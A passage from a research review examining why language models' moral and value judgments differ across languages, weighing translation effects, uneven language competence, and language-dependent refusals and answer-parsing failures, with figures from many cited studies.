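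Using several independent translators shows how much a result depends on one translator's choices. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* reports shifts that mostly persisted when the translator changed, though some reversed direction with reworded items or a different questionnaire. The evidence that answers differ between languages is therefore stronger than the evidence that a particular model shifts in a particular direction in French. Independent translators can also share a weakness. Wang and Hu found identical Swahili translations from systems in two separately developed families.

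### What translation does to test scores

The effect of translation is easier to measure on questions with right answers, because damaging a question usually lowers accuracy. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 "decision models", language models trained to give a probability for each answer option, in English and 13 other languages. Accuracy was 4.1 points lower than in English on items that people had translated, 5.3 points lower on items that the datasets' creators had machine-translated, and only 0.6 points lower on items that Du and colleagues had translated with a language model.

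These groups of items covered different tasks and languages, and that alone could explain the gap. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) reports a similar confound. Its models detected values better in machine-translated sentences than in original English ones, but only because more of the translated sentences expressed any values. The difference disappeared after controlling for this.

Du and colleagues therefore ran a paired control, giving all 25 models the same items in English, in a human translation and in a language model's translation. The items came from Belebele, which tests reading comprehension, and XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another.

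| Accuracy on identical items | English | Human translation | Language model's translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | 98.8% | 94.1% | 97.7% |
| XNLI | 91.2% | 81.2% | 87.1% |

The models did better on the language model's translation in all 23 combinations of test and language, and 12 of the differences were statistically significant. In Tamil reading comprehension, the gap with English shrank from 15.3 to 6.2 points. So the choice of translator affects scores even when the task and language stay the same, at least for these two tests and this one translating model.

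Du and colleagues suggest that language models' translations stay closer to the English, which makes them easier for other models to process than text written or translated by a person. If that is right, a low score on a human translation may reflect the models' difficulty with wording that follows the English less closely, more than mistakes by the translator.

Thellmann and colleagues measured how translation errors affect accuracy. They used DeepL translations of English tests into official EU languages, had several AI models mark the translation errors, and compared eight language models' answers on items with and without errors. After controlling for whether a model could solve the English original and for flaws in that original, a translation error was associated with a 6 to 8 percentage point drop in accuracy. Among items the model had solved in English, the drop was 6 to 11 points.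 GPT-5.2, the most reliable of the models marking errors, found at least one in 63% of the translated observations, which implies an overall loss of about four points.

These are correlations, and even GPT-5.2 often disagreed with professional translators about where the errors were. When Thellmann and colleagues estimated how the models would rank without translation errors, the ranking hardly changed. So the errors seem to affect different models in much the same way, as one would expect if a flawed text pushed them all in one direction.

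Translation can also make a test too easy, by preserving English phrasing that helps a model find the answer. Lin and colleagues call this the "translation tax" and separate it from errors of meaning:

*score on the translated test − score on a naturally worded version = T + E*

T is the gain from leftover English cues, and E is the change, usually a loss, caused by errors in meaning. Nobody can observe the score on a perfectly natural version of the same test, so researchers have to estimate T indirectly, and their estimates disagree. In one estimate, three English-centred models scored 2.2 points lower on questions translated into Chinese and back than on the originals, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 4.4. Excluding one model that often failed to give a readable answer reduced the gap to 1.5 points, and the interval then included zero.

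For another estimate, a language model rewrote the Chinese questions in more natural Chinese. Scores rose by 2.5 points on average, but the interval again included zero. Scores rose by 10.3 points on questions that Lin and colleagues had classed as heavily marked by translation and fell by 1.5 on lightly marked ones. This difference is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the classes depended on the models' earlier answers. All the English-centred models had answered the "heavily marked" questions correctly in English, and at least one had answered each wrongly in Chinese. Some of those failures were probably bad luck, so scores would tend to rise on a second attempt anyway. The same models had answered all the "lightly marked" questions correctly in both languages, so their scores on these could not improve.

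### What carries over to moral questions

All these figures come from questions with right answers, and a six-point loss in accuracy can't be converted into points on a moral scale. But the findings that translation errors are common and that they change models' answers apply to moral questions too. The errors are also harder to spot there. An error that ruins an arithmetic problem shows up as an answer that doesn't match the key, but if "deters" becomes "brings about" in a moral scenario, the model gives a reasonable verdict on the altered scenario and nothing reveals that the question changed.

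Translation can hide real differences between languages as well as create false ones. If a language model translates a moral dilemma but keeps the English phrasing, the answer may also stay close to the English one. A study that uses such translations could find little difference between languages, even if people who write their own questions in Hindi get quite different answers.

Skórski's Polish posts are the best evidence that moral meaning survives translation. Classifiers trained to recognise which moral foundation a post appeals to scored only 0.01 to 0.02 lower in Polish than in English, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In a sample of the translations, only 1.5% contained serious errors, such as reversed meanings. At that rate, a 62-item questionnaire would have about one seriously mistranslated item. These figures are encouraging, but the translator and the model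 that graded the sample were both versions of Claude Sonnet.

However, Skórski's result is better evidence about moral topics than about moral verdicts, because a translated post can keep its moral subject and still call for a different verdict. For example, "loyalty matters here" and "loyalty doesn't matter here" are both about loyalty. Du and colleagues found a similar split. Translation barely changed the models' accuracy at identifying a text's topic. But their accuracy at judging toxicity, perhaps the closest of the tasks to moral judgment, fell by 37 points in Swahili and 20 in Thai on human-translated items. Those two drops are probably not typical, since the models were only 57% accurate at judging toxicity even in English.

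### When the answer is translated too

Scoring a model's replies can involve a second translation. Samway and colleagues gave eleven models 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, such as privacy or free movement. GPT-4.1 wrote the scenarios in English, and the researchers used Google Translate to put them into seven other languages. The models replied in a paragraph, the researchers translated each non-English reply into English, and GPT-4.1 scored it from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it). A difference between languages could therefore come from the translated question, the model's judgment or the translation of its reply.

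The models endorsed restrictions least in English, slightly more in Romanian, Zulu, Arabic and Russian, and clearly more in Chinese and Hindi. GPT-3.5 varied most, from 2.82 in Spanish to 4.6 in Hindi. On a second set of scenarios, based on the European Convention on Human Rights, the average was 2.85 in English and 3.39 in Chinese, and all eleven models scored higher in Chinese.

Samway and colleagues checked the first set of scenarios by translating them back into English and measuring how similar their embeddings were to those of the originals.

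| Language | Average similarity | Lowest for any scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.955 | 0.876 |
| Chinese | 0.952 | 0.838 |
| Romanian | 0.942 | 0.814 |
| Hindi | 0.938 | 0.771 |
| Arabic | 0.935 | 0.599 |
| Russian | 0.922 | 0.144 |
| Zulu | 0.812 | 0.540 |

If damage in translation explained the differences, endorsement should shift most in the languages with the lowest similarity. But Spanish and Chinese have almost the same similarity, and only Chinese shows a large shift. Zulu has by far the lowest similarity and a smaller average shift than Chinese or Hindi. This counts against translation as the main cause, but only weakly, because a scenario can score high even when its meaning has changed. Romanian averaged 0.942, with no scenario below 0.814, yet "deters" became "brings about" in one of them. Repeating the experiment after native speakers correct the Chinese and Hindi scenarios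 would be a stronger test.

Samway and colleagues had another model, Gemma 3 27B, score replies both in their original language and in English translation. The two sets of scores were close for most languages. In Zulu, the replies looked more favourable to restrictions and more extreme when scored in English, so part of the Zulu shift may come from scoring translations rather than from the models' answers. But Gemma may read Zulu badly, which makes its scores for the original replies an unreliable standard. Only a Zulu speaker could judge which set is more accurate. Zulu results also differed widely between models, from 1.74 for Claude to 4.30 for Qwen 2.5.

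Asking the model for a number avoids the second translation, but the number may not measure the same thing as a written reply. Samway and colleagues found that some models' numerical ratings differed considerably from the scores given to their written replies. For Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 2, the mismatch was largest in English, where no translation was involved.

### Official wordings and native-origin items

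One reply to the view that translation changes the question is to use wordings from survey organisations, which have long dealt with this problem. According to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), the World Values Survey translates its questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of a country's population speaks as a first language. There were more than 50 translations for its seventh wave. Questions repeated from earlier waves keep their earlier wording, which makes answers comparable over time but also preserves any mistakes in that wording.

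Official wordings work best for comparing a model with people. If a model and a group of Egyptians answer the same Arabic questionnaire, both are responding to the same words, flaws included. Official wordings work less well for comparing a model's Arabic answers with its English ones, because the questions may differ slightly in meaning between the two versions. Aksoy found that answers differed between languages even with official translations of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, so machine translation can't be the only cause, but human translators' choices could also contribute.

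Test items originally written in the target language avoid translation, but they have no English version to compare them with. Lin and colleagues had this problem when they compared the translated Chinese MMLU with questions from Chinese regional exams. DeepSeek scored 7.8 points lower on the translated test, and Qwen scored 12.5 points lower. Translation may have lowered the scores, but the two tests also cover different subjects in different styles. Likewise, if a model judges dilemmas originally written in Hindi more strictly than ones originally written in English, the Hindi dilemmas may describe worse behaviour.

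Dilemmas first written in different languages become somewhat easier to compare when each is translated into the other language. Suppose researchers translate one set from English into Hindi and another from Hindi into English. If translation softens the wording, the model should be more lenient in Hindi on the first set and in English on the second. If the model is instead stricter in Hindi on both sets, the act of translating is probably not the cause. But a Hindi moral term that is harsher than its nearest English equivalent would also make the model stricter in Hindi on both sets. The effects of translation and culture are then hard to separate, because the harsher term is part of how Hindi speakers talk about right and wrong.

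## The case that models reason less well in some languages

Farid and colleagues give an example in which a model had to judge whether someone had a reasonable explanation for no longer exercising with a trainer. The explanation was that the trainer had been overworking and was taking a break. In English, Chinese, Russian and Spanish, the model answered that this was reasonable. In Arabic it answered that it was not, because the trainer could no longer train effectively and carrying on with her would be pointless. That argument is a reason to stop, so it contradicts the verdict, and the Arabic answer looks more like a slip in reasoning than a view specific to Arab culture.

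On the competence view, many differences between languages come from errors like this one. A model may misread a word or lose track of who did what. It may write a shorter chain of reasoning that stops at the first consideration, so that it covers Timmy's promise to his friend but not the customers' privacy. Or it may fail to understand the question and pick an option anyway. If such errors are more common in Hindi than in English, the verdicts will differ even if the translation is perfect and the model applies the same values in both languages.

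One might expect errors to cancel out over many items, leaving the average unchanged. Usually they don't.

### How guessing imitates a moral difference

Suppose a model answers yes to a share *p* of a set of items in English. In Swahili it understands only a share *c* of them and judges those as it would in English. It guesses on the rest, and a share *g* of its guesses are yes. Then:

*yes rate in Swahili = c × p + (1 − c) × g*

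Suppose a questionnaire describes acts that a model accepts 20% of the time in English. If the model understands 60% of the items in Swahili and guesses evenly on the rest, it will accept 32% and look 12 percentage points more permissive. For acts that it accepts 80% of the time in English, it will accept 68% in Swahili and look stricter. The direction of the apparent moral difference therefore depends on which items the researcher chose. A questionnaire mostly about acts that nearly everyone condemns will make a model look permissive in its weakest languages. Guessing evenly across a five-point scale pulls the average towards 3 in the same way.

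Guesses may also favor one answer. A model that reasons less well in Swahili, and answers "not permissible" whenever it can't work out an item, will look stricter in Swahili on every set of items. That is even easier to mistake for a moral outlook than evenly split guesses.

Comparing several sets of items can help separate guessing from a cultural difference. Suppose the yes rates for two sets are 80% and 20% in English but 50% and 14% in Swahili. The gap between the sets has shrunk from 60 points to 36, so *c* is 0.6. The formula then makes *g* 5%, so the model nearly always answers no when it guesses. Two sets can't prove this, because a real change in values could produce the same two rates. With more sets, the Swahili rates can be plotted against the English ones. If the model is guessing and understands all the sets equally well, the points should fall on a straight line. A cultural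 difference should affect some topics more than others and move them off the line.

### The Defining Issues Test

Researchers first measured language models' moral reasoning across languages in 2024, using models that are now long out of date. Khandelwal and colleagues used the Defining Issues Test, which the psychologist James Rest based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development. In that theory, people progress from reasoning based on their own interests to reasoning based on social rules, and then to reasoning based on abstract principles such as justice and rights.

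After giving a verdict on a dilemma, the respondent reads 12 considerations, such as whether Timmy will lose his job if he doesn't fix the bug. The respondent ranks the four most important, without knowing which stage of development each one represents. The top choice earns 40 points for its stage, and the others earn 30, 20 and 10. The post-conventional score, or P-score, is the number of points out of 100 that go to considerations of abstract principle. Someone who ranks such considerations first and third scores 60.

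| P-score | English | Spanish | Russian | Chinese | Swahili | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 55.7 | 54.1 | 53.3 | 49.4 | 47.4 | 42.4 |
| ChatGPT | 48.1 | 51.2 | 42.3 | 45.3 | 39.1 | 25.6 |
| Llama2-Chat | 48.9 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 36.2 | 30.3 | not tested |

Khandelwal and colleagues interpret the low scores in Hindi and Swahili as poorer moral reasoning. But the test gives higher scores to reasoning from abstract principle than to reasoning from loyalty to rules and roles. A model that had learned a morality based on duty from Hindi text would therefore score lower without reasoning any worse.

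ChatGPT's choices in Hindi centred on personal interests, which one would hardly expect if it had learned Indian values. If it had taken on a morality of duty, the points it lost should have gone to considerations about social rules. Llama2-Chat's choices in Swahili did centre on social rules, so a cultural explanation is possible there.

ChatGPT's Hindi score was also no better than picking considerations at random, and it is probably based on very little data. Each dilemma had 48 runs per language, but the Hindi averages for five of the dilemmas are exactly 10, 20, 20, 30 and 40, which suggests that only a few replies were usable. A sixth dilemma has no Hindi score.

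GPT-4's results are more reliable but harder to interpret. Much of its drop in Hindi comes from three dilemmas. On the Heinz dilemma, about whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife, its score fell from 64 in English to 27 in Hindi. On a dilemma about who should be first author of a scientific paper, it rose slightly, from 64 to 67. A general weakness in Hindi should have lowered both scores. The Heinz score also fell to 34 in Chinese and 38 in Russian, languages GPT-4 generally handled well. Kohlberg made this dilemma famous, and perhaps GPT-4 scored higher on it in English because its training data included many English discussions of it.

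A model that is weak in a language doesn't always give different verdicts in it. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that in Hindi and Swahili the models were either answering at random or, in effect, translating the question into English and giving the English verdict. Llama2-Chat sometimes replied in English to Swahili and Chinese prompts. Random answers would increase the difference from English, while translating would remove it. So a small difference from English doesn't show that the model understands a low-resource language well.

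### Giving the model its values

Agarwal and colleagues tested reasoning skill more directly by stating in the prompt which values the model should apply. In the authorship dilemma, Monica did most of the work on a paper and must decide whether to make her friend Aisha first author. One policy puts loyalty to Aisha above the norms of scientific publishing. Under that policy, the right answer is to make Aisha first author, whatever the model's own values are.

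Each of the four dilemmas came with 18 such policies in opposed pairs, so a model that ignored them and always gave the same verdict would be right about half the time. GPT-4 was right 93.3% of the time in English, 88.4% in Spanish, 87.2% in Russian, 79.4% in Arabic, 71.5% in Swahili, 69.9% in Chinese and 62.7% in Hindi. The Hindi figure is poor for a task that only requires following an instruction. The amount of training text can't fully explain the differences, because GPT-4 scored lower in Chinese than in Swahili.

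A wrong answer could still reflect values, if the model's own view overrides the policy. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recorded each model's verdict without a policy, then counted two kinds of error. "Bias" is how often the model keeps that verdict when the policy requires the opposite, and "confusion" is how often it abandons the verdict when the policy supports it. A model with strong values should show a lot of bias but little confusion, since those values wouldn't lead it to abandon a verdict the policy supports. A model that doesn't understand the prompt should show both kinds of error.

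ChatGPT had the most bias, Llama2-Chat had the most confusion, and GPT-4 had the least of both, so the same low accuracy can have different causes in different models. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the biases in each language reflect culture or just poor performance. They note that every model showed similar biases in English and Spanish, and in Hindi and Chinese, which they take as a hint that poor performance doesn't fully explain the biases.

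### Testing models against native judgments

Farid and colleagues ran a much larger test. The revised version of their paper, which differs from the first version of 2025, covers 13 open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters in English, Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The models judged items of three origins:

- English: MoralExceptQA, with 148 scenarios about breaking a rule, and ETHICS, a much larger benchmark in five parts. A translation model put both into the other five languages.
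- Chinese: 6,072 items per language from CMoralEval, translated from Chinese.
- Native: 194 dilemmas per language from UniMoral, with the majority verdict of people who judged them in that language.

The researchers scored the models with weighted F1, which combines the share of correct answers a model finds with the share of its answers that are correct. A perfect score is 1, and guessing at random scores about 0.5 when the two possible answers are equally common.

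Models still did best in English on the native dilemmas, with an average score of 0.75, compared with 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. If the English advantage existed only because English speakers had supplied the "correct" verdicts, it should disappear when Chinese or native speakers supply them. Farid and colleagues conclude that neither translation nor the origin of the labels can be the main explanation.

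The Chinese items add little to this argument. Farid and colleagues report that the models scored highest on them in Russian, at 0.51, with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind. These scores are roughly what guessing would produce, so they don't establish which language the models judge best in.

The native dilemmas weaken the translation account, though they may still involve some translation. Farid and colleagues report how often a model's verdicts on these dilemmas differ between two languages. That comparison makes sense only if the dilemmas correspond across languages, and if they do, somebody probably translated at least some of them.

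### What the low Hindi score measures

An average of 0.32 is worse than guessing, which is odd if the problem is that models understand Hindi poorly. Individual models' scores on the native dilemmas are more informative.

| Model | English | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
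| Gemma4-26B | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Two Llama models do about as well in Hindi as in English, while the other eleven models score between 0.13 and 0.35 in Hindi. Unreliable Hindi labels can't be the main reason for these low scores, because a Llama model scores 0.79 against the same labels, and no model could do that if they were mostly noise.

The low scores look more like a failure to give usable answers. Suppose the two possible verdicts are equally common and a model always gives the same one. Its F1 is 0.67 for that verdict and 0 for the other, which averages 0.33, close to Qwen3.5-27B's 0.34. The score would be lower if the model always gave the less common verdict, or if many replies contained no readable verdict. Farid and colleagues show one Hindi reply without a readable verdict but don't report how common such replies were.

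Qwen3.5-27B's other results support the same conclusion. On the justice part of ETHICS, it scored 0.93 in Hindi and 0.87 in English, but on the duties part it scored 0.13 in Hindi and 0.93 in English. A model that couldn't read Hindi would do badly on both parts. Each part had its own prompt in each language, and the model had to return its verdict as a number in a fixed format, so a prompt that worked badly in Hindi is a likelier cause of the low score. The 0.32 is therefore weak evidence about moral reasoning in Hindi. The gaps for Spanish, Chinese and Russian are smaller and more believable, but output failures could contribute to them too.

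Models' explanations differed less across languages than their verdicts did. Farid and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B sort Qwen3.5-27B's explanations by ethical theory. Utilitarian reasoning, which weighs consequences, was the most common kind in five of the six languages, at 38% to 56% of explanations. In Hindi, reasoning from duty was the most common, at 38%. The reasoning steps were also broadly similar, though the Hindi explanations were shorter and used fewer morally loaded words.

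This is what the competence view would predict, since a model that applies one set of values but makes more errors in some languages would give similar reasons and different verdicts. The emphasis on duty in Hindi fits the cultural view better, and Farid and colleagues point out that it agrees with earlier work on South Asian values. An expert who checked 40 of the explanations, half of them in Hindi, mostly agreed with the sorting. But all the explanations came from the model with the best overall score, and weaker models may reason less uniformly.

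### Do models do worse in smaller languages?

If competence is the cause, models should have the most trouble in languages with little training text. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this with 19 models in 107 languages. In each of its 460 dilemmas, a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. The dilemmas follow the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected about 40 million human choices.

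For each language, Jin and colleagues calculated how often a model spared humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the unfit, and people of high status over people of low status. They then measured the distance between these six rates and the rates for people in countries where the language is spoken. A distance of zero means full agreement, and the maximum is about 2.45.

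For most models, the number of people who speak a language did not predict this distance. For Llama 3.1 70B, for example, it was 0.58 in English, 0.51 in Hindi, 0.57 in Maltese and 0.37 in Luxembourgish. This at first seems to count against the competence view, since we would not expect a model to be more competent in Luxembourgish than in English.

But the number of speakers is a poor stand-in for the amount of training text. Hindi has far more speakers than Russian, yet Khandelwal and colleagues class it as a language with only a medium amount of text. The distance measure can also reward guessing. Suppose people spare the young 70% of the time. A model that always spares the young is 30 points away from them, while one that understands nothing and picks at random is only 20 points away. GPT-4o Mini, for example, had the worst score of all largely because it gave all-or-nothing answers.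 Llama may score well in Luxembourgish because it is less confident in that language.

Jin and colleagues also provide a rough baseline for how much answers vary with wording alone. They put the dilemmas to two Llama 3 models in five wordings and 14 languages. In 75.9% of cases, at least four of the five wordings produced the same answer. In the remaining quarter, at most three did.

### Weaker overall, better on local matters

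Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025) show in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* that a model's competence in a language is too complex to treat as a single quantity, as we have so far. They tested eight models on everyday factual questions, such as the age at which children start preschool, and varied the language of the question separately from the country it was about.

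Models generally answered questions about the United States better than questions about other countries, even in other languages. In Spanish, Llama-3-8B scored 74.5 on questions about the United States and 58.9 on questions about Spain. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gap was only one point. But on average, the models scored 8.8 points higher on questions about China in Chinese than in English, and 15.7 points higher on questions about Indonesia in Indonesian than in English. On questions about Iran, they scored about one point lower in Persian than in English.

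Some of this advantage may come from the scoring. The accepted answers were originally in the local language, so a model that answered correctly in English could lose points for choosing different words from the translator. But this seems unlikely to explain the full 15.7 points. Models can probably retrieve some local knowledge more easily in the local language, even if they are weaker in that language overall.

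These were factual questions, so the results are not direct evidence about values. But many moral judgments depend on local facts. Judging whether a guest behaved rudely at an Indonesian wedding, for example, requires knowing what guests there normally do, and a model's information about this may be more accurate in Indonesian. Its verdict could then change with the language without any change in its values. On local matters, the English verdict may therefore be the mistaken one, although the competence view usually treats it as sound.

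### How far the best models still lag

Most of these results come from old or small models. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models that were at or near the frontier in 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its benchmark, X-Value, contains 4,750 question-and-answer pairs on public issues in 14 languages. The model must judge whether the values in each answer are appropriate. Native speakers supplied the correct labels, and five AI models, including two of the ten tested, helped find problems that the native speakers had missed. One prompt gave the models only a definition of what counts as appropriate, while the other added a detailed checklist.

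| Average accuracy of the ten models | English | Arabic | Thai | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition only | 69.2% | 76.0% | 70.5% | 74.7% |
| With checklist | 77.6% | 85.2% | 85.1% | 76.5% |

English has no general advantage in these results. The models did better in Arabic than in English with both prompts, and in Urdu they did better than in English with one prompt and slightly worse with the other. Claude Opus 4.6 did 4.5 points better in Urdu than in English with the definition alone, but 9.3 points worse with the checklist. If it simply read Urdu badly, it should have done worse in Urdu with both prompts.

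However, the questions differed between languages, and the English ones may have been harder, so the figures can't show that models judge values better in Arabic than in English. They do suggest that for languages such as Arabic and Thai, poor comprehension is no longer an obvious explanation for a difference in verdicts. X-Value doesn't include Hindi, Swahili or Zulu, so it doesn't measure how far frontier models still lag in languages like these.

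### What the view predicts as competence rises

If errors cause the differences, the differences should shrink as models improve, especially in the languages where models were weakest. If cultural conditioning causes them, improving a model's Hindi should leave the shift in place or even enlarge it, because a model has to learn Hindi speakers' norms before it can express them. Whether better Hindi also brings the model's answers closer to those of Hindi speakers is a separate question.

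The evidence so far is mixed. In 2024, GPT-4 gave more uniform verdicts across languages than the weaker ChatGPT and Llama2-Chat, as the competence view predicts. But its Russian verdicts still stood out, even though it reasoned nearly as well in Russian as in English. In the small 2026 test of sensitive topics, the two larger models varied more between languages than the two smaller ones, though that difference could be due to chance. In Farid and colleagues' tests, the largest Qwen3.5 model was much more accurate in Arabic and Hindi than the smallest, but the largest Gemma 4 model was less accurate in both languages than some smaller ones. A larger model isn't necessarily more competent in every language, so testing this prediction requires measuring competence in each language directly.

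One way to test for misreading is to ask a few factual questions about each scenario, in the same language, before asking for the verdict, such as who made the promise or who will be harmed if Timmy goes to the wedding. The researcher can then compare verdicts only on items that the model understood in both languages. If the difference shrinks to the level of noise, misreading was probably the cause. If it remains, the model may still be reasoning badly from facts it has understood. The policy test that Agarwal and colleagues used can check for that, since a model that applies a stated value correctly in Hindi can evidently reason in Hindi.

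Repeating each question with the options in a different order also helps show whether a model is guessing, because a model that guesses should often contradict itself. If, across these repeats, it nearly always gives one verdict in Hindi and the opposite verdict in English, guessing can't explain the difference.

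## The case that refusals and answering habits create the difference

A model can understand and judge questions the same way in Hindi and English but score differently because it declines to answer some of them in one language. On a ten-item questionnaire scored from 1 to 10, a model answering in English might give eight items an 8 and the other two, on abortion and suicide, a 2, for an average of 6.8. In Hindi, it might give the same eight answers but decline to discuss abortion or suicide. Researchers usually drop missing answers, so its Hindi average would be 8, and it would look more permissive in Hindi even though the eight answers it gave were the same.

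An average covers only the answers left after refusals are excluded, and which answers are left can depend on the language. Answering habits can also distort the recorded answers. If a model leans towards the word "no", or towards the first option in a list, more strongly in one language than in another, the difference will look like a difference in values.

### How answers go missing

Open refusals, like Claude Sonnet 4.6's in Hindi in the small 2026 test, are the easiest to recognise. A model can also hedge by setting out both sides without choosing, or by giving a range instead of a number. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, scored a reply such as "between 5 and 7" as a 6. This keeps the reply in the data but makes a hedge look like a definite opinion.

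Sometimes a model answers but the researcher's software doesn't recognize the answer. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) let models answer English dilemmas with various word pairs, including the French and German for yes and no. The software ignored capitalization in "yes" and "no" but not in "oui" or "nein", so it missed 1,809 answers, all but nine of them in French or German. Anyone who took these for refusals would have concluded that the models were more reluctant to answer in those languages.

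Answers lost in this way aren't necessarily a random sample. At its highest reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often put its answer in bold with the full stop inside the bold markers, and the software failed to read 2,400 of 6,912 replies. Only one of the 2,400 was a real refusal. The software lost more answers on dilemmas where the model leaned only weakly to one side. Huang measured the model's average stance on a scale from −1 (follow the moral rule) to 1 (weigh costs and benefits), and reading the replies more leniently cut it from 0.30 to 0.16. That is a large change, though both estimates are very uncertain.

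The hardest case to notice is a model that answers as an AI when the researcher wanted it to answer as a person. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn asked how important leisure time was in the respondent's life, from 1 (very important) to 4 (not at all important). GPT-4 sometimes answered 1 and sometimes 4, explaining in the second case that an AI needs no leisure. Both answers are valid numbers, so counting refusals would not reveal the problem. If a model answered as a person nine times out of ten in English but only five times out of ten in Turkish, its average would be 1.3 in English and 2.5 in Turkish, and it would seem to have learned that Turkish speakers care less about leisure. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn didn't measure whether the switching varies by language, but they found it serious enough to exclude every prompt that didn't ask for a human or national perspective, the kind most earlier studies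 had used.

### How often models give an answer that can be scored

The valid-reply rate is the share of prompts that yield a scorable answer. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn measured it for ten models in 11 languages, using 63 questions from the World Values Survey and a questionnaire on workplace values. They ran the models in late 2024 and April 2025, so the figures are dated, but they show how much the rate can differ between two languages. These are the rates for some of the models when the prompt asked for a reply from a human's perspective.

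| Valid replies | Persian | Russian | Chinese | Hindi | Japanese | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 96% | 38% | 42% | 100% | 96% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 36% | 78% | 70% | 64% | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 73% | 92% | 96% | 83% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | 100% | 91% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4's average in Persian is therefore based on about a third of its replies, while its average in Japanese is based on nearly all of them. Poor command of a language can't be the only reason for invalid replies, since GPT-3.5 gave a valid reply to every prompt in Hindi but to only two thirds in English. The culture in question doesn't seem to be the reason either. When Bulté and Rigouts Terryn kept the prompt in English and changed only the nationality the model was to adopt, the rate of valid replies varied much less than it did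 between languages.

Models were least likely to give a valid reply when asked how proud they were to be a citizen of their country, and next least likely when asked whether abortion is justifiable. The rate of valid replies also varied with the instructions. GPT-4 gave valid replies to 55% of prompts that asked for no particular perspective, and to 96% of English prompts that asked it to answer as a person of a named nationality. A study that compares plain prompts with cultural personas may therefore be comparing answers to different sets of questions.

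The problem has become smaller in some recent models and larger in others. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models in seven languages, with and without naming a country. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-235B hardly ever refused, and gave usable answers to between 96% and 99.7% of the questions, depending on the type of prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave usable answers to about 92%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash to between 79% and 86%. Both refused mainly in Arabic, though Gemini also refused some questions in Russian and Hindi.

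The earlier Gemini 1.5 Pro answered nearly every question Bulté and Rigouts Terryn asked it, while GPT-4 was among the worst at answering. The two studies used different questions and prompts, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they give no reason to expect refusals to disappear as models improve. A model's refusals also don't seem to be tied to one language across tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused consistently in Hindi in the small test, but on the survey questions it had trouble in Arabic instead.

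The survey study also allows a rough check on how much the missing answers matter. For each question, Wedgwood and colleagues calculated the distance, from 0 to 1, between the model's English answer and the answers of people in the relevant country. Three of their prompts name a country in different ways, but the English answer and the people stay the same, so the average distance should be identical for all three. For GPT-5.4 it was 0.343 or 0.344 each time. For Gemini it ranged from 0.362 to 0.368, presumably because Gemini left different questions unanswered under different prompts. This small variation suggests that the missing questions didn't distort Gemini's averages much, at least by this measure.

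A more serious difficulty for this explanation is that answers also shift in models that answer nearly every question. When only the language changed, GPT-5.4 answered 99.7% of the questions, and its answers still differed from its English ones by an average of 0.137. Gemini answered 85%, and its answers differed by 0.128. The study asked each question only once under each condition, so some of this shift is noise, but refusals can't have produced it.

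### More refusals in English

*CIVICS* (Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues, 2024) found that five open models, now old, refused more often in languages where developers had tested them more. Native speakers collected 699 statements in German, French, Italian, Turkish and English from governments, news agencies, parties and campaign groups. The statements covered immigration, LGBTQI rights, disability rights, social welfare and surrogacy. The researchers asked each model whether each statement was true, presenting the non-English statements both in the original language and in English translation.

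Of the 351 refusals, 240 were replies to English translations. The German statements drew 77 refusals in English and 29 in German, and the Italian ones drew 52 in English and 23 in Italian. The statements were the same in both languages, so their topics can't explain the difference. A likely cause is that refusals learned in English post-training carried over only partly to other languages.

Alibaba's Qwen produced 257 of the 351 refusals, so the study's result is largely about one model. The study also used another model, Command-R, to identify refusals. Command-R may have missed some in Turkish because its post-training didn't include that language.

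The models also gave different reasons for refusing. The most common phrase in Qwen's English refusals was about lacking access to real-time information, while in Llama's it was about responses that perpetuate harm. Qwen seems to have treated questions such as whether a country should admit more skilled workers partly as requests for current facts, perhaps because the prompt asked whether the statement was "true". A refusal for that reason is weak evidence of what the model would judge to be right.

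### What the missing answers could change

Without knowing what a model would have answered, a researcher can still work out the highest and lowest results that the missing answers allow. If a model answers a share *r* of the prompts and approves in a share *a* of those answers, then:

*r × a ≤ approval rate over all prompts ≤ r × a + (1 − r)*

The lower bound assumes every missing answer would have been a disapproval, and the upper bound assumes every one would have been an approval.

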